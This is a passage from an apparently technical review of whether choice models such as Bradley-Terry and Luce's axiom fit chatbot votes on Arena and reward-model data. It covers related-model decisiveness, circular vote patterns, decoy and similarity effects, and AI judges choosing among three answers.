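Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, looked for studies that had compared predictions from these experiments with people's actual choices. They found eight, six of which had enough data to combine. The models correctly predicted the choices of 88% of the people who took up a product or service (95% confidence interval 81% to 92%), but only 34% of those who declined (95% confidence interval 23% to 46%).

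At these rates, if 20 people in 100 would accept a new vaccine, the model would predict that about 70 would, made up of 18 of the 20 acceptors and 53 of the 80 decliners. The forecasts still contain some information, because the model correctly identifies about 34% of the decliners, whereas labelling 88% of people as acceptors at random would identify only 12%.

A wrong scale cannot explain this pattern. If the model predicts a better than even chance that someone accepts, changing the scale, μ, moves that chance closer to 50% or further away, but never below it. The error is more likely in the model's constant term, people's general readiness to say yes. Accepting a vaccine in a survey takes no effort, whereas accepting a real one takes a trip to the clinic. Respondents might accurately report that they care twice as much about side effects as about price, yet overstate how likely they are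 to go. The combined figures do not test this explanation, because they record only who accepted and who declined.

Transport researchers have dealt with both problems since about 1990 by combining surveys with records of real trips. They estimate one set of taste weights from all the data, but give each source its own scale and fit the constants to the real trips. The surveys provide information about options that do not exist yet, and the trip records keep the forecasts realistic.

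A developer could do something similar before using an old reward model with new annotators. Suppose the model scores one answer two points above another, which implies that 88% of the original annotators would prefer it. If the new annotators differ from the old ones as Thomas and colleagues' online workers differed from the students, only 70% would prefer it. The order of the answers would still be right, and the developer could estimate the extra noise from a modest number of new labels. Those labels should include some pairs on which the old model was confident. If the new annotators' majority goes the other way on many of them, as the paid participants' majority did on three of Ruggeri's questions, the two groups' tastes differ, and correcting for noise won't make the old scores fit.

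## Whether one score per option fits chatbot votes

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. It compares the same two chatbots hundreds or thousands of times, so researchers can use the votes to test the product rule directly.

### How Arena collects votes and fits scores

A visitor to the site types any prompt and sees answers from two chatbots labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site names the chatbots only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to give so many people a common standard for scoring single answers.

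Later evidence supports that decision. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, as if visitors were becoming harder to please. But among votes that named a winner, the stronger chatbot's share showed no trend in 2024, when people cast most of the votes. Votes from different months can therefore share one set of scores, at least for comparing chatbots.

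Arena fits those scores with the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. It shows new and leading chatbots more often than others, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The fit therefore divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so that every pair counts as if it had been shown equally often. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a study of disagreement among Arena's voters, also leaves out the "both are bad" votes and uses a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

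The fit can include terms besides the chatbots' scores. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, added terms for an answer's length and formatting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats in May 2026. It also added terms for the advantage of the left-hand answer and of models from the same organization as the earlier replies. These terms shift the gap between two chatbots' scores but don't change how steeply the odds rise with that gap.

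Arena's *FAQ* gives practical reasons for using Bradley-Terry: it is well proven for paired comparisons, quick to compute and easy to extend. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that votes may not follow the model, and calculate margins of error that remain valid even if they don't. Those margins measure how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, so they can be very narrow even when the scores predict some head-to-head results badly.

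### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used two recordings of the same piece of music, but later writers usually tell it with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at one to one. The two buses are equally good, so each option should get a third of the trips, which means adding the blue bus would cut driving from 50% to 33%. A more sensible forecast keeps driving at 50% and splits the rest between the buses.

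Arena never shows three answers at once, but the same problem arises with pairs. Suppose the blue bus is like the red one in every way except that it arrives a minute earlier. Almost everyone choosing between the buses will take the blue one. A minute hardly matters when the choice is between a bus and the car, so people might choose the blue bus over the car 51% of the time and the red bus over the car 50% of the time. The odds of blue over red should then be (0.51/0.49) × 1 by the product rule, or 1.04 to one, so only 51% of people would choose the blue bus over the red one.

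Chatbots also come in families of near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or large and small models from one generation. Someone comparing two versions can ignore what they have in common and judge only the few details that differ. If Debreu's reasoning applies, votes between models in the same family should be more lopsided than their scores imply. This matters to developers because they need to compare a new version with the old one before releasing it.

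### Votes between related chatbots

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes. Without using the votes, they sorted the pairs of chatbots into versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s(i) − s(j))

where s is a chatbot's score and k is a multiplier for each kind of pair, fixed at 1 for unrelated chatbots. The multiplier measures decisiveness. At k = 1.37, a pair for which Bradley-Terry predicts 55% comes out at 57%, and one for which it predicts 70% comes out at 76%.

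| Relation | Pairs in 2024 data | k, ties dropped (95% interval) | k, all ties kept as a third outcome | k, ties as half wins | k in 2025 data, ties dropped (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Same lab, other generation | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

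Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, two sizes of one Meta model, are an example. Based on their results against the same other chatbots, the larger one should win 60.3% of the decisive votes between them. It won 64.7% of 7,797 votes, or about 340 more than predicted, and that gap is roughly eight times the sampling error in the head-to-head result. The log-odds of a win were 0.61, compared with a predicted 0.42, so the multiplier for this pair is about 1.45. On Arena's scale, the larger model leads by 73 points based on the two models' results against other chatbots and by 105 points based on their direct matchups.

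Bakshi and colleagues repeated this calculation without fitting scores, for every pair with at least three opponents in common. They compared the log-odds from a pair's own votes with the log-odds that the product rule implies from votes against the shared opponents. The direct log-odds were 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 times the implied ones for related chatbots, in the same order as the table, and 0.99 times for unrelated chatbots. The product rule therefore holds well on average for the large majority of Arena's match-ups, which is good evidence for the simple model. Individual pairs still scatter around the predictions more than expected by chance, with 1.71 times the variance in the 2024 data.

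The effect does not seem to come from how Arena schedules match-ups, although Arena shows new chatbots unusually often just after launch, frequently against their predecessors. Giving every chatbot a new score each week barely changed the multipliers, and leaving out each chatbot's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated chatbots launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

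The 2025 data cover 53 newer chatbots but have a thirteenth as many votes. All three multipliers were again above 1, though each interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. Together, they differ from Bradley-Terry by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004 with a slightly looser cut-off for including pairs). The 2025 estimates are consistent with the 2024 ones but too imprecise to show that the effect is equally strong.

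### Ties

Ties make the size of the effect less certain, especially for versions. Related chatbots tie more often, with ties making up 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, against 35% between unrelated chatbots. Counting a tie as half a win moves every result towards 50%, and moves results between related chatbots further. A chatbot that wins 65% of decisive votes scores 59.8% if 35% of all votes are ties, and 58.4% if 44% are. This explains why the multipliers are smallest under Arena's own way of counting.

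Dropping ties has the opposite problem. If voters click "tie" whenever two answers seem close, dropping those votes leaves only the clearer cases, and it removes more votes for relatives. In a simple model of this behavior, tie rates of 44% for relatives and 35% for other pairs would produce a multiplier of about 1.07 even if the two groups didn't differ in any other way. That would explain a modest share of the amount above 1 in the multipliers of 1.37 and 1.26, but more than half of it in the 1.12 for models from the same lab.

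Bakshi and colleagues' preferred check keeps ties as a third outcome and allows for related models tying more often for reasons specific to them. The multipliers for sizes and for the same lab hardly change. The multiplier for versions falls to 1.21 when both plain ties and "both are bad" votes count as ties, and rises to 1.43 when the "both are bad" votes are left out. Comparisons between related models are more decisive under every rule they tried.

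### Two derivations of the multiplier

Thurstone's full law of comparative judgment allows correlated impressions. Suppose each chatbot's appeal on a given occasion is its score plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and the noise for i and j has correlation ρ. The variance of the difference is then 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

P(i over j) = Φ( (s(i) − s(j)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) ).

The higher the correlation, the less noise remains in the comparison and the steeper the curve. If unrelated chatbots have correlation ρ₀, the multiplier for a related pair is

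k = √( (1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ) ).

If ρ₀ = 0, the estimates of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The true correlations are probably higher, since even unrelated chatbots share much of their training text. This matches the bus example, where anything that makes someone like buses more today raises the appeal of both buses equally and so cancels out when the two are compared.

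The nested logit, which economists developed in the 1970s for cases like Debreu's, leads to the same place. It sorts options into nests of similar ones, such as all the buses, and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1 that falls as its members become more alike. Inside a nest, people choose by a logit with scores s/λ. The nest as a whole then competes with the other options as if its worth were

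(sum of exp(s/λ) over the nest)^λ.

If the car and both buses each have a score of 0, the buses' joint worth is 2^λ and the car's worth is 1. At λ = 1 the buses get two-thirds of the trips, as Luce's axiom requires, and as λ approaches 0 their share falls toward one half.

When the only two options come from the same nest, the choice between nests disappears and

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))/λ)).

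The multiplier is therefore k = 1/λ, and 1.37 corresponds to λ = 0.73. The nested logit also requires the multiplier to be at least as large for closer relatives as for more distant ones. The 2024 estimates meet this requirement, but votes on two answers cannot test the model's predictions for larger menus.

The wording of the answers gives some support to both derivations. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes were more decisive between chatbots that used similar words. Once this similarity was taken into account, knowing the chatbots' family added almost nothing to predictions of decisiveness in the 2025 data, though it still improved them in the 2024 data. In both years, similar wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning did, as one would expect if voters compare what they can see at a glance.

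### Multipliers on new chatbots

A stricter test is whether multipliers learned from some chatbots improve predictions for others. Bakshi and colleagues set the details of such a test before running it, though they had already analyzed the newer votes for other purposes. They took the multipliers from the 2024 data, scored the 2025 chatbots using only votes between unrelated chatbots, and then predicted the votes between related ones.

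The result was inconclusive. The error measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. The multipliers reduced it by 0.14 thousandths per vote, with a 95% interval from 2.92 thousandths worse to 1.68 thousandths better. Even multipliers fitted to the new votes would have reduced it by only 0.40 thousandths, so the test had little chance of detecting a benefit. Related chatbots usually have similar scores, and for them a 10% steeper curve changes the predicted percentage by only about one point.

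The old multipliers also tended to overcorrect. A single multiplier of about 1.1 would have fitted the new related models best in 2025, and resampling whole labs gives an interval of 0.89 to 1.28. A developer should therefore not use the 1.37 multiplier to adjust the odds between its own models.

### Limited attention

Debreu's objection concerns options that are easy to compare. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the opposite case, in which voters miss a difference that matters. The idea comes from Matějka and McKay's work on the cost of attention, though Xing's formula is a simplification that does not follow from theirs in general:

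log-odds that A beats B = η + β × (value of A − value of B).

The values are those a voter would assign after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how strongly the value gap affects the vote, and η is a bias unrelated to value, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair.

An even split can then mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few voters notice, such as giving a correct dosage instead of an invented one. Bradley-Terry gives the two answers similar scores in both cases. Collecting more votes doesn't help tell the cases apart, because it only gives a better estimate of the total η + β × gap. When attention is low, halving β also roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to find out which answer is better.

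A comparison by Chiang and colleagues suggests that Arena's voters do miss things. Graduate students rechecked a sample of votes, using a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Arena's voters had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B 81% of the time. The two students who rechecked these votes preferred GPT-4 Turbo 89% and 87% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference between voters and experts to voters' mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

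If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, limited attention shrinks all the gaps between scores by the same proportion, which leaves the ranking unchanged. When β varies between pairs, limited attention can distort the ranking. In Xing's main example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and η is zero throughout. The table uses one of the scales for which Xing reports the result.

| Pair | Value gap | β | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
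|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority favors the better option in every pair. But if each pair gets equally many votes, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their total wins. With 100 votes per pair, A gets 60 wins against B and 60 against a third option, C, for a total of 120. B gets 40 wins against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. The fitted model therefore ranks B first and gives it a 53% chance of beating A, although A wins 60% of their actual votes.

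This can happen only if voters find the large gap between A and C harder to see than the smaller one between B and C. That could be so if B and C are near-copies, laid out alike so that their one difference stands out, while A is organized differently.

### Circular patterns in the votes

If one score per option fits perfectly, the log-odds around any loop of options add up to zero. In Xing's example, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing looked for such loops in a release of 57,477 Arena votes, dropping ties and every pair of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. Xing divided the variation in the log-odds into a part that a single set of scores can reproduce and a circular part that it can't.

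The circular part was 4.2%. Sampling error produces some circularity even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted model. The circular part averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and fewer than 1% of them were as circular as the real votes (p = 0.008). This is convincing evidence that no single set of scores fits, but the misfit is small. After correcting for noise, using one score per chatbot loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. The result weakens when ties count as half wins (p = 0.06).

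Votes can have a circular part without circular majorities, as Xing's example shows, but Arena's votes have both. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a circle among votes on tasks with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. A single circle is weak evidence, because three evenly matched chatbots would form one by chance a quarter of the time. The votes also had an overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat every other model.

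### Attention, similarity or pooling

Explanations based on limited attention and on similarity seem to predict opposite results for near-identical chatbots. Bakshi and colleagues argue that if voters struggle to tell two chatbots apart, their votes should be less decisive than the scores imply, whereas votes between related chatbots are more decisive. This counts against the simplest attention account, in which similar answers are always harder to compare.

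It doesn't refute Xing's theory, because the theory doesn't specify which pairs get a high β. Two versions of a model may give answers so alike that a voter immediately spots the one line that is wrong. In that case β is high for near-copies, and Xing's formula is equivalent to Bakshi and colleagues' formula. But this flexibility also means that the theory would fit almost any pattern of votes. Xing proves that for any assumed values, some choice of η reproduces the observed percentages exactly.

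Xing's evidence that attention causes the circularity is weak. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers take effort to check, but the coding figure alone could be due to chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematical prompts, whose answers are also hard to check.

Pooling different voters could produce both findings even if every voter follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half of all voters like a lab's style and score both its old and new models one point higher for it, while the other half dislike the style and score both one point lower. Every voter scores the new model half a point above the old one, and a rival's score would be midway between them if style didn't count. The new model then beats the rival 78% of the time among voters who like the style and 32% among the rest, or 55% overall. The old model beats the rival 45% of the time. From these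 two overall results, the product rule implies that the new model should beat the old one 60% of the time. It actually wins 62% of the time, because both models have the same style and only the half point counts. The implied multiplier is 1.27, about what Bakshi and colleagues found for sizes.

The three sets of log-odds in this example don't add up to zero around the loop either, so the same mixture of voters would show up in Xing's test.

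Differences between prompts can have the same effect as differences between voters. Chiang and colleagues used an AI judge on 30 prompts per topic and found that GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. If two related chatbots are both strong at code and weak at poetry, pooling the topics will hide part of the gap between them when each is compared with a third chatbot. Bakshi and colleagues found that related chatbots tend to be strong and weak on the same topics. Yet giving each chatbot a separate score for each of 20 topics did not lower the multipliers. Either pooling across prompts is not the main cause, or 20 topics are too few to capture its effect.

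Pooling voters who differ only in how careful they are seems a less likely explanation. It would make the pooled curve steeper for small score gaps than for large ones, and related chatbots tend to have small gaps. But for unrelated chatbots with similar gaps, the direct log-odds were still 0.98 to 1.00 times the implied ones.

Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of similarity within a single vote from differences in taste between voters. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so each pair of answers gets only one vote.

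### Ranks, head-to-head odds and reward models

The misfit hardly matters for Arena's main purpose. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2024 scores for family relations, the average chatbot moved by 2.2 points and none by more than 8. No chatbot moved more than three places, and no two relatives swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated chatbots, and these votes largely determine the scores. Ordinary sampling can affect the top of the ranking more than the misfit does. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* shows that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change which chatbot comes first.

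The odds between related models are less reliable. On votes held out from the fit, plain Bradley-Terry scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. That shifts the predicted win rate by around one percentage point for a typical pair, but by more than four for the two Llama models.

A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one can avoid the problem by having people compare the two directly. In simulations based on the 2024 estimates, 3,000 votes between the two versions estimated the win rate to within about 0.9 points. With 3,000 votes between the new version and unrelated chatbots, the error was 2.7 points, and more votes would hardly have reduced it. About 260 direct votes were enough to get within 3 points.

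Reward models are often trained on pairs of answers from the same language model, which are about as closely related as answers can be. But a reward model scores each answer to a given prompt, so if Arena's misfit comes from pooling prompts, reward models may not share it. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, most of them of Reddit posts. Comparisons between two summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 relative to comparisons between a human-written summary and a model's. In the part of the data that the original researchers had used to train reward models, the multiplier was only 1.02. Votes between two models' summaries were also less decisive when the texts were more alike, the reverse of the pattern on Arena.

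## Whether the other options on the screen change the choice

Arena shows two answers at a time, but other projects show more. PRISM's participants rated up to four replies on one screen, and OpenAI's annotators have ranked as many as nine. A developer who breaks such a ranking into pairs treats each pair as if the annotator had seen only those two answers. This is safe only if the other answers left the odds between those two unchanged, as they would under Luce's axiom. Psychologists call a change in those odds a context effect, and they have mostly studied three kinds.

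### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose half of a shop's customers choose printer A, which prints 20 pages a minute and lasts 8 years, and half choose printer B, which prints 30 pages a minute and lasts 5 years. The table uses invented shares to show what can happen when the shop adds a third printer.

| Effect | Added printer | Share of A | Share of B | Share of added printer | Odds of A over B |
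|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B only) | | 50% | 50% | | 1.00 |
| Attraction | 16 pages, 7 years | 60% | 38% | 2% | 1.58 |
| Compromise | 10 pages, 11 years | 45% | 30% | 25% | 1.50 |
| Similarity | 21 pages, 7.5 years | 27% | 46% | 27% | 0.59 |

In the attraction effect, the new printer is a decoy, an option that is worse than A in every respect but not worse than B in every respect. Here the decoy is slower than A and wears out sooner, but it outlasts B. Hardly anyone buys it, yet A gains customers. In the compromise effect, the new printer is slower and more durable than A, which makes A the middle choice, and A gains customers relative to B. In the similarity effect, the new printer is nearly identical to A and takes customers mostly from A, as the blue bus does from the red one in Debreu's example.

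All three effects change the odds between A and B, so each of them rules out Luce's axiom. The attraction effect also breaks a weaker rule called regularity, which Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, state as

P(A from the larger menu) ≤ P(A from the smaller menu).

Under this rule, adding an option can't raise another option's share. The similarity effect is consistent with it. The compromise effect violates it only when the middle option ends up with a larger share than it had before the new option was added, which doesn't happen in the table.

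Every random utility model obeys regularity, which means that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. If A has the highest total of value and noise among three options, it still has the highest total when one of the others is removed. A nested logit can reproduce the similarity effect, but neither it nor any mixture of logits can reproduce the attraction effect, which violates regularity. A developer who found the attraction effect in annotators' choices would need a model in which an answer's value depends on the other answers on the screen.

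### Why pairs can't reveal these effects

To measure a context effect, a researcher has to compare choices between A and B with and without a third option. Data that contain only pairs never include menus of three. Regularity can't fail in such data either, because the only menu smaller than a pair is a single answer, which gets 100% of the choices. Pairs can still contradict the product rule, as some of Arena's votes do, but that rule compares choices across three pairs and doesn't test how people choose when all three answers are present.

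Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a related limit for Thurstone's model with correlated impressions. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average values and correlations give exactly the same pairwise percentages, so collecting more pairwise labels can't show which combination is right. For example, when three answers are equally good, every pair splits 50–50 whether or not the impressions are correlated. If the impressions are independent, each answer wins a third of the choices when all three are shown. But if A and B are near-copies whose appeal rises and falls together, C wins about half and A and B win about a quarter each.

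Asking annotators for the best of three answers does identify the correlations. The proof uses the fact that if B beats C but is not the best of the three, the order must be A, B, C. The probability of that ranking is therefore how often B beats C minus how often B is the best of the three, and the six ranking probabilities determine the model. But Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume a random utility model throughout, so their method can measure the similarity effect but would misclassify an attraction effect.

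### The replication record

In 1982 the consumer researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the first attraction effect. It contradicted regularity, which Luce could until then describe as the only axiom of choice that no data had contradicted. Later researchers reported the effect in choices between gambles and between consumer goods, and in cats, hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds.

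Most of the human studies described every option with numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability rating of 7.2. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) instead ran 19 experiments in which people tasted drinks or jelly beans, looked at photographs of hotel rooms, or chose among named films or brands. None produced a significant attraction effect. The share of the target, the option the decoy resembled, rose by at most five points in three experiments and fell in fourteen. In one of those fourteen, adding half-strength grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and cherry lowered the share of normal grape from 53% to 39%. Frederick and colleagues call this reversal a repulsion effect.

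Their results are close to what Luce's axiom predicts. The decoys won about 6% of choices on average. Under the axiom, they would draw these from the other two options in proportion to those options' shares, lowering the targets' share by about three percentage points. The targets' share actually fell by about six points, or about four without the two largest drops, for popcorn and bottled water.

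Two more experiments kept the options the same and changed only how people saw them. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and some also saw a decoy with a 23% chance of $507.

| Share choosing the risky target | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Chances shown as numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Chances shown as the shaded part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |

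The second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, gave the same pattern: a rise from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels. In a third experiment, people first had to estimate the chances from the wheels. They did so accurately and the decoy still had no effect, so misreading the wheels is unlikely to be the reason.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, across 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable effects. That is significantly fewer than they should have found if the effect were as general as its reputation suggests. Describing the options in words or showing them in pictures substantially weakened the effect.

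Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that such failures were to be expected when people already strongly prefer one of the main options, can't easily see that the decoy is worse than the target, differ in how much weight they give to each attribute, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett then used films to design a test that avoided all of these problems. They reported in 2021 that the decoy had an effect of almost exactly zero.

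A decoy can raise the target's share even when the options are not described with numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed people photographs of olive oil bottles, where a bigger bottle cost more. Adding a decoy, a big bottle that was only partly full, raised the share of the full big bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%. The researchers excluded 24 people who picked a decoy, too few to account for the rise. They argue that people can see bottle size as a quantity, which makes the target look larger beside its decoy. When the options differed in qualities such as colour or shape, decoys reduced the target's share.

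Perception researchers have had a similar dispute. People asked to pick the largest rectangle showed an attraction effect when the shapes stood in a line, but they showed the reverse in some studies that arranged the shapes in a triangle. Rath and colleagues think the rectangles made poor decoys. If the target measures 10 by 5 and the competitor 5 by 10, a decoy with an area of 40 is smaller than both, so it doesn't favour either. They designed star shapes so that people could easily tell that the decoy was smaller than the target but not that it was smaller than the competitor. The stars produced an attraction effect even in a triangle, while rectangles in a triangle produced no overall effect.

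This account can't explain everything either. In Frederick and colleagues' first gambling experiment, 86% of people who saw numbers preferred the safe bet to the target. Presumably at least as many would have preferred the safe bet to the decoy, which was worse than the target. The decoy was therefore clearly inferior to both bets, yet adding it doubled the target's share.

In the most recent general test, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed their methods and analysis in advance and had people choose between apartments. They found an attraction effect across their conditions, but its strength depended on whether people saw numbers or graphs and on the order of the options. Even the graphs represented quantities, so the experiment doesn't contradict the failures to find the effect with tastes and films.

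### What to expect from passages of text

Chatbot answers are closer to the films than to the toaster ovens, because annotators don't see numerical scores for qualities such as accuracy and tone. Two of Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions for a weak effect are also common in annotation. Annotators disagree about how much detail or caution they want, and an answer that is worse in every respect may not look worse until someone checks its facts. The laboratory results therefore suggest little or no attraction effect for most sets of answers.

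The exceptions are probably menus in which one answer is visibly a worse version of another. Suppose one answer about fixing a leaking tap is a numbered list of eight steps, another briefly explains the likely cause, and a third repeats the list but stops at step five. Annotators can quickly see that the third answer is worse than the full list because it has fewer steps, but it is much harder to compare with the explanation. Developers get such menus when they sample several answers from one model and a length limit cuts some of them short.

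If the third answer is a near-copy of another and similar in quality, the similarity effect is the more natural prediction. Samples from the same model will often be near-copies, so a developer who asks raters to pick the best of several should expect these samples to split the vote.

### Human judgments of documents

No published experiment appears to have added a decoy to a set of chatbot answers and asked human annotators to choose. The closest experiment is from web search. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) had crowdworkers rank three documents by relevance to a topic. Document A was relevant and B was not. The third was either C, a decoy that resembled B but matched the topic less well, or D, which resembled neither A nor B. Workers ranked B first 35% of the time when the third document was C, and 12% of the time when it was D.

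The change is too big for Luce's axiom. A was the most common first choice in both groups. When D was the third document, B won 12% of first places, so A must have won at least 44%, and the odds of B over A were at most 0.12/0.44, or 0.27. When C was the third document, B won 35%, so A can't have won more than 65%, and the odds were at least 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. Replacing D with C therefore multiplied the odds of B over A by about two or more.

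It is less clear that this was an attraction effect. Eickhoff had no group that saw only A and B, so the experiment can't show whether C raised B's share above what it would have been without C, and regularity may have held. Because B and C were on the same theme, the workers may also have inferred that the searcher had that theme in mind, which would be a sensible reason to rank B higher.

In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for decoys in the records of three laboratory studies in which 103 people in total searched the web in Chinese. A page had a decoy if a similar but much less relevant page appeared near it in the results. The odds of a click were 1.2 to 2.4 times as high for pages with a decoy as for similar pages without one, and people also rated the pages with a decoy as more useful.

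This is weak evidence for a context effect, because the two groups of pages may have differed in quality. A page could have a decoy only if it was clearly more relevant than something else, so the worst pages couldn't have one. A comparison page, however, could be up to two grades less relevant than the page it matched. The analysis adjusted for position in the results, task and user, but not for relevance. Searchers can also click on several results, so clicking on one page doesn't have to mean skipping another.

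An experiment with chatbot answers would cost less than most annotation projects. Researchers could show one random group two answers and another group the same two plus a shortened copy of one of them. They would need about 1,600 choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share choosing the answer that was copied. Detecting a rise as large as the one Frederick and colleagues found with gambles would take only about 200 choices from each group.

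### Three-answer menus with AI judges

Bakshi and colleagues did run a controlled menu experiment with chatbot answers, but language models made the choices. Eight models answered 200 prompts from Arena. Four other models, acting as judges, then picked the best answer from menus of two or three, for a total of 138,400 judgments. The experiment tested the similarity effect. It compared a menu containing two related models, S₁ and S₂, and an outsider T with a menu in which an unrelated model U of about the same strength replaced S₂:

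shift = log-odds of T over S₁ beside S₂ − log-odds of T over S₁ beside U.

Under Luce's axiom, the shift is zero. It is positive if the votes for S₂ come mostly from the related answer, S₁. If all three answers are equally good and S₁ and S₂ are indistinguishable, T gets half the votes and S₁ gets a quarter, so the shift is log 2, or about 0.69.

The average shift, pooled over prompts, was 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), and it was positive for all four judges. A shift of that size would change a 50/50 split between T and S₁ to 52.5/47.5. In a nested logit with equally good answers, the shift is (1 − λ) × 0.69, so 0.10 corresponds to λ = 0.86. The multiplier that Bakshi and colleagues found for versions of one model on Arena would imply a shift of 0.19.

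Pooling can produce a shift even if the judge obeys Luce's axiom on every prompt. Suppose S₁ and S₂ each have a worth of 3 on a coding prompt and 1 on a poetry prompt, while T and U each have 1 on the coding prompt and 3 on the poetry prompt.

| Menu | S₁ and T on the coding prompt | S₁ and T on the poetry prompt | S₁ and T on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁, S₂, T | 43% and 14% | 20% and 60% | 31% and 37% |
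| S₁, U, T | 60% and 20% | 14% and 43% | 37% and 31% |

On each prompt, the odds between S₁ and T are the same in both menus. But averaged across prompts, T goes from losing to S₁ to beating it when S₂ replaces U, because S₂ competes with S₁ on the prompt where S₁ is strong.

Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within prompts, and the average shift fell to 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a shift of 0.12 each. The estimates for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were slightly negative and could be due to chance. Related models also tended to do well on the same prompts, as the pooling explanation requires. Reward models score an answer to a given prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for them, and it is consistent with at most a small similarity effect on average.

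For three of the four judges, a nested logit with nest parameters estimated from pairs predicted the three-answer choices worse than Luce's axiom did. When S₁ and S₂ were a larger and a smaller model of the same generation, Claude Haiku 5.5's choices departed from the axiom in the opposite direction to the nested logit's prediction, with the larger model taking votes from the outsider. An attraction effect with the smaller model's answer as the decoy could produce this pattern, but the experiment wasn't designed to test for one.

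Language models can show the attraction effect when the options are described with numbers. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, when they chose between job candidates with numerical qualifications. The effect was strongest when one candidate was better than the decoy on every measure, as it is in people.

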